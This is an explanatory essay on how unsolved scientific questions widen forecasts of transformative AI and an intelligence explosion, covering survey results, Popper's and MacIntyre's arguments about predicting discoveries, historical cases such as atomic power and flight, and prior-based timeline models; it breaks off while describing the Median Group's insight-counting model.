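# How Much Unresolved Science Limits Forecasts of Transformative AI and the Singularity

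## What is being forecast and which questions science has not answered

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters give dates ranging from next year into the next century. Some of that spread arises because people use similar names for different events. The rest comes from factual disagreements, several of them over scientific questions that nobody has answered, such as whether current methods can reach human ability at all, or how much faster AI would improve once it did its own research.

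### The events people forecast

Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, notes that forecasters often express this definition in measurable terms, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The philosopher Toby Ord's threshold, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, is AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

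Human-level AI is AI that can do every task, or nearly every cognitive task, at least as well as people. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), and surveys call the "every task" version high-level machine intelligence. These definitions concern ability rather than effect, so such a system could exist in a laboratory for years before it changed much outside. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish the date when a capability first exists, the date when people widely use it, and the date when its effects show up in productivity or employment. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades, though the comparison is loose because software spreads much faster than electric motors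 did.

The singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a period in which AI improves AI so fast that changes come faster than anyone can predict them. This would supposedly happen through a loop in which AI does AI research, the research yields better AI, and the better AI does the next round faster. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two sources for the idea, I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the first "ultraintelligent machine" and Vernor Vinge's later essay on the coming technological singularity.

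The choice of target, or even its wording, can shift a forecast by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. They asked a smaller group about the full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. That group's combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

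The forecasts for tasks and for occupations are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and do not claim to know the cause. If respondents followed their instructions, slow adoption by firms cannot explain the gap, because both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. (Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text, wrongly describe the occupation question as one about economic deployment.) The questions did differ in other ways. The occupation group first considered truck drivers, surgeons and two other jobs, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Only the task group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Wording alone can change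 forecasts substantially. In the same survey, people who gave a probability for fixed years put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while people who gave a year for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The gap between tasks and occupations persisted in the next round, for which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives medians of 2042 and 2098.

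### Whether human-level AI is one threshold

Some critics reply that human-level AI is not a definite threshold because machine abilities are so uneven. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that AI has won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while a top model reads analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. People manage 90.1%, according to Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026). If such gaps persist, machines will far surpass people at some tasks before matching them at others, and any date chosen in between for the arrival of human-level AI will be arbitrary. Sarma and colleagues accept much of this argument. They treat AGI as a family of related concepts and allow that abilities may never even out. They also describe Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal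 to replace the threshold with a profile over ten areas of human cognition, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst deficits.

Still, "all tasks" is a coherent target even though machines' abilities are uneven. Suppose every task has a date on which machines first match people at it. Uneven abilities spread these dates far apart, but the date for all tasks is just the latest of them and is as well defined as the others. The objection does show how demanding the target is, because one hard task can delay it by decades. That may explain part of the 69 years, since people who have just named a last occupation are thinking about the hardest case. Forecasters often choose an easier target for this reason, such as when AI could replace 99% of present remote jobs.

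Ord argues that the term AGI can be useful even though some vagueness remains. He compares it to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers planning a route can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud or above it, although no single step takes them across an edge. The distinction helps them plan from the valley but is of little use in the thin mist at the boundary. Ord thinks AI is now approaching the equivalent boundary for AGI. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current systems already count as AGI, and he would set the bar only a bit higher.

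Human-level AI may be the wrong target to watch, even if it is coherently defined. AI that had mastered AI research but still misread clocks might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, and the world could change beyond recognition before AI could do every human task. The date of human-level AI is therefore a poor substitute for the date of transformative AI, and vice versa.

### A timeline is a distribution

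A timeline is properly a set of probabilities, one for each year, although in everyday speech the word means a single year. F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by the end of year t. The median is the year in which F reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the year F reaches 10% to the year it reaches 90%, leaving a 20% chance that the event falls outside it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is known for early forecasts, publishes his full probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Ord's 2026 reading of it, published by Forethought, the likeliest single year is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that this happens by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for his version of transformative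 AI, has a median of 2038 and an interval from 3 to 100 years away.

Both distributions have a short left side and a long right tail, because the event cannot happen before today but there is no limit on how late it could happen. The long tail makes a single year misleading as a forecast. Kokotajlo's figures imply a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of planning for the wrong one. An average would be no better than a median, because any chance that the event never happens makes the average infinite.

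Ord suspects that a fair amount of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Those who worry about the risks point out that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, while more conservative commentators answer that 10 to 20 years is more likely. On his distribution, both are correct. Press coverage tends to leave out the distribution. By the time Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, 2027 had become an illustrative early case for him rather than his median estimate, yet many outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Forecasters sometimes encourage this reading. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 update from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

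### Three kinds of ignorance

A distribution can be wide for quite different reasons. The mildest is an unknown number in a known model. Suppose human-level AI needs a training run of size N, today's largest run has size C, and runs grow by a factor g each year. The wait in years is then

log(N/C) / log(g).

Sarma and colleagues report that frontier training runs have grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If a forecaster knows N only to within a factor of a thousand, the forecast date is uncertain by about five years at fourfold growth and about four years at sixfold growth. The error's effect on the date is known, and better measurement would reduce the error.

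Uncertainty about which model is right is harder to handle. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had used the length of programming tasks that AI can finish to forecast when coding will be automated. They now also use AI's revenue and how much it speeds up software engineers, partly because they cannot tell what task length would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite length would. Measuring task length more precisely does not remove that uncertainty. Forecasters usually respond by taking a weighted mixture of the rival models. Suppose one model gives an 80% interval of 2028 to 2034, another gives 2040 to 2060, and a forecaster trusts them equally. If both are normal distributions, the mixture's 80% interval runs from about 2029 to about 2057, and its median falls between 2034 and 2040, a period that is unlikely under either model.

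Human-level AI may also require an idea that nobody has had yet. No formula has a term for such an idea, and trends cannot reveal it, because extrapolation assumes that things carry on as before. A forecaster can only assign some probability to worlds where human-level AI depends on a missing idea, and guess how long the wait will be. That guess can control the forecast. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that no new idea is needed and AI arrives by 2040, and a 30% chance that one is needed and AI arrives later. The forecast then reaches 90% on the date by which AI has arrived in two thirds of the missing-idea worlds. That date is the upper end of the 80% interval, and it depends entirely on how long people take to have the idea and put it to use, so better figures for chips or algorithms will not change it.

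### Four open questions

AI in late 2026 is strong at some tasks and weak at others. In July, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best systems often finish programming tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that an OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. He also described an AI manager of a real café in Stockholm that ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no way to cook them. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that a Stanford panel judged in November that scaling, using ever more data and computation, is running into limits on both. Yet Wiblin had reported that a composite of 40 benchmarks had risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before.

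Evidence like this fits early dates and late ones, because four questions remain open.

The sufficiency question is whether present methods, scaled up and refined, can reach human-level AI without a new idea. These methods train large neural networks on very large datasets and then by reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever earned a reward. Sarma and colleagues consider this question arguably the central disagreement in the field. Present methods might lack original insight or the ability to learn from few examples, among other things.

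Even if the methods suffice, nobody knows how much computation they need. Some forecasters use the human brain as a reference point, but estimates of its computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude. Modest changes in the assumptions can shift the forecast date by decades.

It is also unclear what measured progress means for real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later, so the two groups disagree largely about what the scores imply. Wiblin knows of no test that can show whether the gap between AI's performance on tidy, checkable tasks and on messy ones is closing.

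The last question is how many times software efficiency will double when cumulative research effort doubles, once AI does the research. This measure of the returns to research is usually written r. Wiblin thinks that if a company replaced its whole staff with AI, progress might only become twice as fast, because there would be too few computers to run experiments on, or it might become 10 or 20 times faster. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, who broadly agreed that AI would gradually become an autonomous developer of AI but did not agree on what would happen after that. Academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

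## Whether a discovery can be predicted before it is made

If human-level AI depends on a missing idea, anyone who predicts when it will arrive is also guessing when someone will have that idea. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had proved that nobody can predict this by scientific methods. He set out the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against communists, fascists and others who claimed to know the laws of history.

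### Popper's argument

Vaden Masrani, a critic of long-range forecasting, quotes the preface at length in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Popper's argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
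4. So there can be no theory of history that works like theoretical physics and yields predictions.
5. Historicism, Popper's name for the search for such a theory, therefore has a mistaken aim.

Popper accepted that economists can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions, and he applied his argument to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge affects them. If human-level AI requires an idea no one has had yet, the argument applies to its arrival.

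The whole argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's short defence was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the preface, illustrates this with the internet. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would already have had that knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery.

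Popper did not count this as a proof, but he gave one in *The Open Universe* (1982), crediting the technique to Alan Turing. The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Suppose a computer tries to work out today everything it will have concluded by next week. It has to run through next week's calculations, including any that the prediction itself triggers, and no shortcut works in every case. By the time it finishes, next week's results are already known. Popper held that the same limit applies to predictors who share their results, and therefore to a whole society of scientists.

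A contradiction of the kind Turing used gives a shorter argument. Suppose a machine could always predict whether it would answer yes or no to tomorrow's question. Its owner could instruct it to give the opposite of the answer it predicted, which would make the prediction false.

Karl Popper's argument in *The Open Universe* that no calculator can predict its own future applies only to prediction with certainty. The biologist John Maynard Smith accepted that conclusion in his review of the book for the London Review of Books. He also agreed with Popper that tiny differences in starting conditions can grow into enormous ones, which makes exact prediction impossible even if every event has a cause. Weather behaves this way, yet forecasters still give useful odds of rain. Similarly, a proof that nobody can know the science of 2040 with certainty does not show that all probability estimates about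 it are worthless.

### The wheel and the thinking machine

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's argument with a story in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that predicting the invention of a radically new concept makes no sense, since the prediction would have to contain the concept.

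The wheel story works so well because having the idea of a wheel is most of inventing it. Suppose the man had predicted instead that within ten years somebody would find a way to move a heavy stone with a tenth of the usual effort. He could have made that prediction without describing a wheel. His companion could have bet against it, and ten years later they could have agreed on who had won. People who forecast human-level AI are in much the same position, because they name a level of performance and leave the method open. MacIntyre's argument implies that they cannot say what the missing idea is, but they can still ask whether somebody will have had it by 2040, or whether any idea is missing.

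The philosopher Charles Taylor doubted that MacIntyre's argument needed unpredictability. *A Response to MacIntyre* (Taylor, 1972) traced the unpredictability of many human events to people's interpretations of themselves, which help make those events what they are. If that is the main source of unpredictability, revolutions should be harder to predict than new machines.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, applied Popper's philosophy to AI in his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*. He holds that human-level AI is physically possible because a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. But he thinks human brains are unique in their ability to create new explanations, and that programmers cannot specify this ability the way they specify what other programs should do. According to Gizmodo's *Will philosophy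 unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, he concludes that AI has to wait for a major breakthrough in understanding how human thought and consciousness work.

In a text published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch also pointed to earlier predictions that had failed. Turing had expected people to speak of thinking machines without fear of contradiction by 2000, and Arthur C. Clarke had expected such machines by 2001. Deutsch judged that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he said in a talk at Cambridge that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

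Deutsch claims that an idea is missing and that nobody can foresee when it will come. Popper's argument supports only the second claim. The first concerns the sufficiency question, which logic cannot settle. Deutsch thinks an idea is missing because of his theory of what minds do, much as Paul Allen and Mark Greaves had argued from brain science a year earlier.

Deutsch's claim that progress in AI is never progress in AGI makes his view hard to test, because it implies that no benchmark score or mathematical result by a machine can count against him. Popper considered a theory flawed if no conceivable event could refute it. Deutsch's theory does not quite have that flaw, because building human-level AI with present methods would refute it. But that refutation would come too late to help anyone forecast human-level AI.

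### Laws and trends

Masrani used Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh most in deciding what to do now. The main objections he considers come from Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel argued that astronomers and climate scientists do make long-run predictions, and that forecasting AI may be harder than forecasting the climate of 2100 but differs only in degree. For example, one can ask what a brain's worth of computation will cost if Moore's law continues, meaning that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling regularly. He added that social and economic developments are all "impossible to predict" in Popper's sense, and nobody concludes that we should stop preparing for them.

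Masrani replies that the climate and AI cases differ in kind, because climate science has laws and AI forecasting has only trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in mid-2061 because gravity works everywhere and always, whereas trends can stop. He argues that *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* went wrong by extending trends as though they were laws. Climate predictions rest on the greenhouse effect and the known physics of water vapour, and he asks what the corresponding laws are for superintelligence.

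Masrani's argument has some merit, but climate is an awkward example for it. How warm the world is in 2100 depends on how much carbon people burn, which depends partly on inventions nobody has made yet. Climate scientists therefore give a separate projection for each path that emissions might take. Even the physical projections are less certain than the contrast suggests. Masrani quotes Nate Silver's report of a 2008 survey in which only 19% of climate scientists thought their models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead.

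An AI forecaster can also make conditional projections from assumed growth in computation. But the forecaster must then infer ability from computation, and Masrani is right on the narrower point that no established law relates the two.

He also quotes Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters, as saying that nobody has shown that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict ten years ahead beyond the obvious. This objection is better for resting on a track record rather than on logic, because a better record would overturn it.

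Masrani later narrowed his position. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* (2023) he disputes the view of Brett Hall, a populariser of Deutsch's ideas, that every prediction about people is mere prophecy. Masrani argues that if all such predictions were bound to be wrong, anyone could get them right by predicting the opposite. He now accepts predictions that name an event, the conditions and a time, and rejects an undated singularity. His rule allows the prediction that if computation keeps growing at its present rate, machines will be able to do 99% of today's remote jobs by 2040. In the earlier essay he had called "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical, although that claim does give a date.

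His answer to Hall is also a problem for sceptics. "Human-level AI by 2040" and "no human-level AI by 2040" cannot both be wrong. Anyone who concludes from Popper that human-level AI must be far away has made a forecast about the growth of knowledge, and needs evidence for it just as an optimist does.

### Atomic power, flight and the Moon

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester. *The Times* reported the next day that he had dismissed the hope of getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew. When physicists fired particles at nuclei, nearly all the particles missed, and the beam used far more energy than the hits released.

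The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London, and it irritated him. By his own account, he realized that autumn that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would do it. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium, which they had not been looking for. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

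This fits MacIntyre's argument up to a point. Nobody could have predicted the chain reaction in detail without inventing it, and Szilard did invent it. But his patent application also shows how much one can say about a discovery before making it. He knew what the element had to do and could have told a colleague what to look for. In 1934, though, he had no good way of knowing whether the search would take four years or forty. Once Hahn and Strassmann had published, physicists had a definite material to measure and could plan much of the remaining work.

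Wilbur Wright was wrong about his own project. He told the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908 that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Their glider had produced much less lift that summer than published tables had led them to expect. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured lift themselves, and they flew on 17 December 1903. Wright was telling the story against himself seven years later, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, he probably knew as much about the problem as anyone alive, and he mostly lacked good measurements. His error shows that a forecast can miss badly even when no radically new concept is needed.

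Both men were too pessimistic, but people retell these stories because the experts look foolish in them. Turing and Clarke were too optimistic. A handful of famous mistakes shows that experts can be wrong by decades, but it is very little evidence of whether today's experts are too pessimistic or too optimistic.

The Moon landing, by contrast, relied on science that was already settled. On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Engineers could calculate the orbits from Newton's mechanics, and they had the equation relating a rocket's fuel to its speed, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published in 1903. They still had a great deal to invent, but they could list what they lacked and put people to work on each item. Projects based on settled science can still run late.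 NASA once hoped to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2007, but launched it in December 2021.

Forecasters who think present methods are enough might compare AI to the Apollo program, although AI has no equivalent of the rocket equation, while those who think an idea is missing might compare it to atomic power in 1934, or even in 1932, before Szilard had thought of the chain reaction. A forecaster can reasonably give some weight to both views. Because the content of the missing idea is unknown, the odds of finding it have to be estimated from something else, such as how long comparable discoveries have taken.

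### Predicting discoveries from data

In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) tried to predict discoveries directly. They represented a scientific field as a network of concepts, in which two concepts are linked when enough papers in a year mention both. A machine-learning model uses the network to estimate which pairs will be linked one to five years later, and how strongly. They built the model for quantum computing, then repeated the test on robotics, advanced materials and brain implants.

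They measured how often the model ranks a pair that turns out to be linked above a pair that does not. Guessing would score 0.5. Their model scored between 0.954 and 0.967 in all four fields. Earlier models scored about 0.90, but on different data. Predictions five years ahead were about as good as predictions one year ahead.

This is a weaker answer to Popper than it first appears, because the model only pairs concepts that already have names. It could not have predicted the wheel before anyone had thought of one. At long range, its most useful clue is whether a link already exists, so part of its score comes from knowing that connected ideas tend to stay connected. Maillart and colleagues also say that they forecast precursors of breakthroughs, not breakthroughs themselves, and they leave it to later work to check whether the predicted links lead to important papers.

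*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) tests whether AI models can predict particular results. It turns 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, in eight disciplines, into questions for six models. The models had to predict whether a stated result would appear by a certain date, choose which of four methods would succeed, propose methods of their own, and guess when results would become public.

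GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79.2% of the time on results that came after its training data ended, against 25% for guessing. It did much worse without options to choose from. Its own proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the method that had worked, even though graders found many of the models' proposals fairly feasible. This is roughly what MacIntyre would lead one to expect, because the multiple-choice options already included the method that worked and the model only had to recognise it.

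The models' results look worse on the yes-or-no questions, but these results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1% and no model scored above 52.6%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57.03%. But GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on findings from before its training data ended, which it might have read about, so its low score on later findings is weak evidence about its ability to predict discoveries. Many of the questions required models to judge whether a very specific claim was the real finding or an altered version of it.

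The experiment on dates separates the two better. Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web for material from before its cutoff, which raised its score for dating later results by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Letting it search the whole web, where it could find the answer, added another 0.44. Background knowledge therefore closed only a small part of the gap.

Given the same evidence about 100 advances in AI, human participants answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, one of the weaker models. However, the participants took the test after many of the advances had happened. They were told to skip anything they recognised, but some half-remembered results may have helped them.

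All six models tended to predict advances later than they happened, by a median of four months for the best model and more than two years for GPT-4o. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, was 79.6%. Asked when it would reach 83%, all six models predicted a date later than May, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%.

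## How to give odds to ideas nobody has had

Forecasters can estimate the odds of finding an idea they cannot describe by measuring how much effort has already failed to produce it, or by looking at how long comparable searches took.

### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person hears how much effort went into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI, and must then estimate the odds that it will be built in the years ahead. Davidson counts a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a person doing the same work.

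Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After N sunrises and no failures, Laplace put the chance of another at (N + 1)/(N + 2). By 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the same rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. However, the rule also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten, even though ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast.

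Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the first-year probability, p. In the version he prefers, the chance of success in the next year, after n years of failure, is 1/(1/p + n). To get the chance of success within m more years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

m / (1/p − 1 + n + m).

By 2026, 70 years had passed without success. The formula then gives a 5.6% chance of success in the next ten years if p is 1/100, 2.6% if p is 1/300, and 0.9% if p is 1/1000.

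It is hard to judge p directly, but easier to judge what it implies for a century of work. A p of 1/100 means even odds of success in the first 99 years. A p of 1/300 means a 25% chance in the first 100 years, and 1/1000 means 9%.

The 70 years of failure greatly lower the estimated chance of success only for people who began as optimists. If p was 1/1000, the chance for the coming year is now 1/1070, while Laplace's 1/2 has fallen to 1/72. Davidson concludes that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 was relying mainly on a belief that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, and not on the field's failure so far.

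The formula also gives wide intervals. With p at 1/300, the median wait from 2026 is 369 years, and the 80% interval runs from 41 to about 3,300 years.

### Where the first-year probability comes from

Davidson estimates p from four comparisons, all of which he calls fairly weak. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they are all successes, so he discounts them and puts p between 1/3000 and 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that p should be below about 1/130. He also finds that applying the method to every transformative technology people are now trying to build would predict more of them per decade than he thinks plausible, unless p is below about 1/100.

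The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled. It used a statistical method that accounts for the conjectures still open. The results closely fit a curve on which half the conjectures are still open after 117 years, so each open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being settled per year. On that curve a conjecture's age makes no difference, so one that has been open for a century is as likely to be settled next year as a new one.

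AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort these figures. Problems solved within a month rarely become famous conjectures, which likely makes the typical wait look too long. The rate at which conjectures are solved may also be changing. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI, so he trusts this comparison least, even though it has the best data.

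He puts p between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. In a second calculation, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as one attempt. He assumes that this total grows by 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research in general, so a year of AI research contains as many attempts as two and a half years in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 then count as 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as 40. With p at 1/300, the formula gives an 8% chance by 2036 instead of 4%, because the additional future attempts raise the estimate by more than the additional past failures lower it.

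Counting attempts by computation raises the estimate further. Each 1% increase in the size of the largest training run so far counts as an attempt, and these runs were growing very fast. Davidson's central estimate becomes 15%, partly because he gives weight to counting only from recent years, when computers became powerful enough to compare with a brain. He also had to guess how much companies would spend, and his cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. If spending rises faster than assumed, more attempts happen sooner, but each larger run that falls short of AGI also counts as a failure.

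These are the chances Davidson published for AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from 2020:

| What counts as an attempt | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Averaging over these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, he put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. For 2100 he gave 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. If there was still no AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

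A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide to the report, called the method useless because AI research had no clear first trial and nobody could sensibly assign one a probability. Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of separate trials, but argues that the formula just describes a spread of beliefs about the total effort AGI will take, and that the choice of inputs matters more than the shape of the curve. This seems right, but it also means that the answer can be no better than the judgement used to choose p.

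A more serious limitation is that Davidson excludes all evidence about how close AI is to human ability, which many people would consider the most important evidence. He therefore offers his figures as a starting point for people to revise. The omission matters less to a forecaster who has already estimated the chance that an idea is missing and only wants to know how long it would take to find. But p must then apply to the search for that idea, and the right comparisons may be different.

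### Forecasting when the path will become clear

People may see human-level AI coming well before it arrives, so Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, tried to forecast when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained. Their introduction, quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New Paper* (MIRI, 2013), compares this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off.

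They argue for a Pareto distribution. After T years without success, the chance of waiting at least t more years is

(T / (T + t))^a,

where a is a positive number that the forecaster has to choose. One of their reasons is that this formula follows from a constant yearly chance of success whose size nobody knows. Each year of failure is a reason to think the chance is low, so the longer people have already waited, the longer they should expect to go on waiting. If a is 1 and T is 70, there is a 12.5% chance of success within ten years and a 50% chance within 70, but it takes 630 years to reach 90%. These odds are close to Laplace's, and Davidson's formula has the same shape with 1/p − 1 + n in place of T.

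Fallenstein and Mennen conclude that people who want to make AGI safe should pay particular attention to plans that would work if it came soon, even though the expected wait is long. The example above gives a 12.5% chance of success within ten years, while a bell curve with the same median of 70 years and a standard deviation of 30 gives only 2%.

The forecast is hard to score because people disagree about whether progress toward transformative AI has already begun. Researchers who think present methods are enough would probably say it began several years ago. Those who think an idea is missing would say nobody has found an approach that could lead there.

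### Several ideas in sequence

Human-level AI may need more than one new idea. Suppose it needs only one, and the hazard rate is a constant 10% a year, so the chance of finding the idea in the next year doesn't depend on how long people have been looking. The median wait is then 7 years, and the 80% interval runs from 1 to 23 years. Now suppose it needs three such ideas, and people can start looking for each one only after finding the one before. The median wait rises to 27 years, and the 80% interval runs from 11 to 53 years.

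Requiring three ideas instead of one widens the interval from 22 years to 42, but the late end is now only about five times as far away as the early end, compared with about 22 times for one idea. The relative spread shrinks because quick discoveries partly offset slow ones. For k ideas with hazard rate h, the average wait is k/h and the standard deviation is √k/h, so three ideas triple the average wait but multiply the standard deviation by about 1.7.

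Needing several ideas makes an early arrival especially unlikely, because every search has to be quick. The chance of finding everything within five years is 39% if one idea is needed and 1.4% if three are.

The forecast also depends on whether researchers can look for the ideas at the same time. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems that its author thinks researchers must solve: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. If each had a hazard rate of 10% a year and they had to be solved in order, the median wait would be 57 years, with an 80% interval of 32 to 93. If separate teams could work on all six from today, the median would be 22 years, with an interval of 11 to 41. A forecaster who accepted the list and the rates could still be unsure of the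 date by decades.

These intervals are too narrow for real forecasting, because nobody knows that the hazard rate is 10%. If the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, and is the same for every idea, the interval for three ideas in sequence widens from 11–53 years to about 8–86. This is because a long wait for the first idea suggests that the rate is low and the others will probably take a long time too, so quick discoveries are less likely to offset slow ones.

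Splitting AGI into several requirements slightly raised Davidson's estimate for 2036. With p at 1/300, one requirement gave 4.2%, two gave 5.4% and a hundred gave 6.9%. The estimate rose because he kept the chance of success in the first century at about 25%. Having many requirements makes success in 1960 much less likely, so more of that 25% falls in later decades, including the years up to 2036. He also assumed nothing about how many requirements were still unmet in 2020. Someone who knows that three ideas are still missing should give much lower odds for the next few years than someone who knows only that there were once three to find.

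### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to measure how quickly the necessary ideas arrive. It assumed that progress in AI depends on accumulating insights that improve ability without using more resources, according to a passage quoted in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*. Epoch AI explains that the group listed past discoveries it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a design from the 1990s that lets neural networks handle long sequences such as sentences. The group then fitted a straight line to the number of discoveries since 1945 and extended it into the future.

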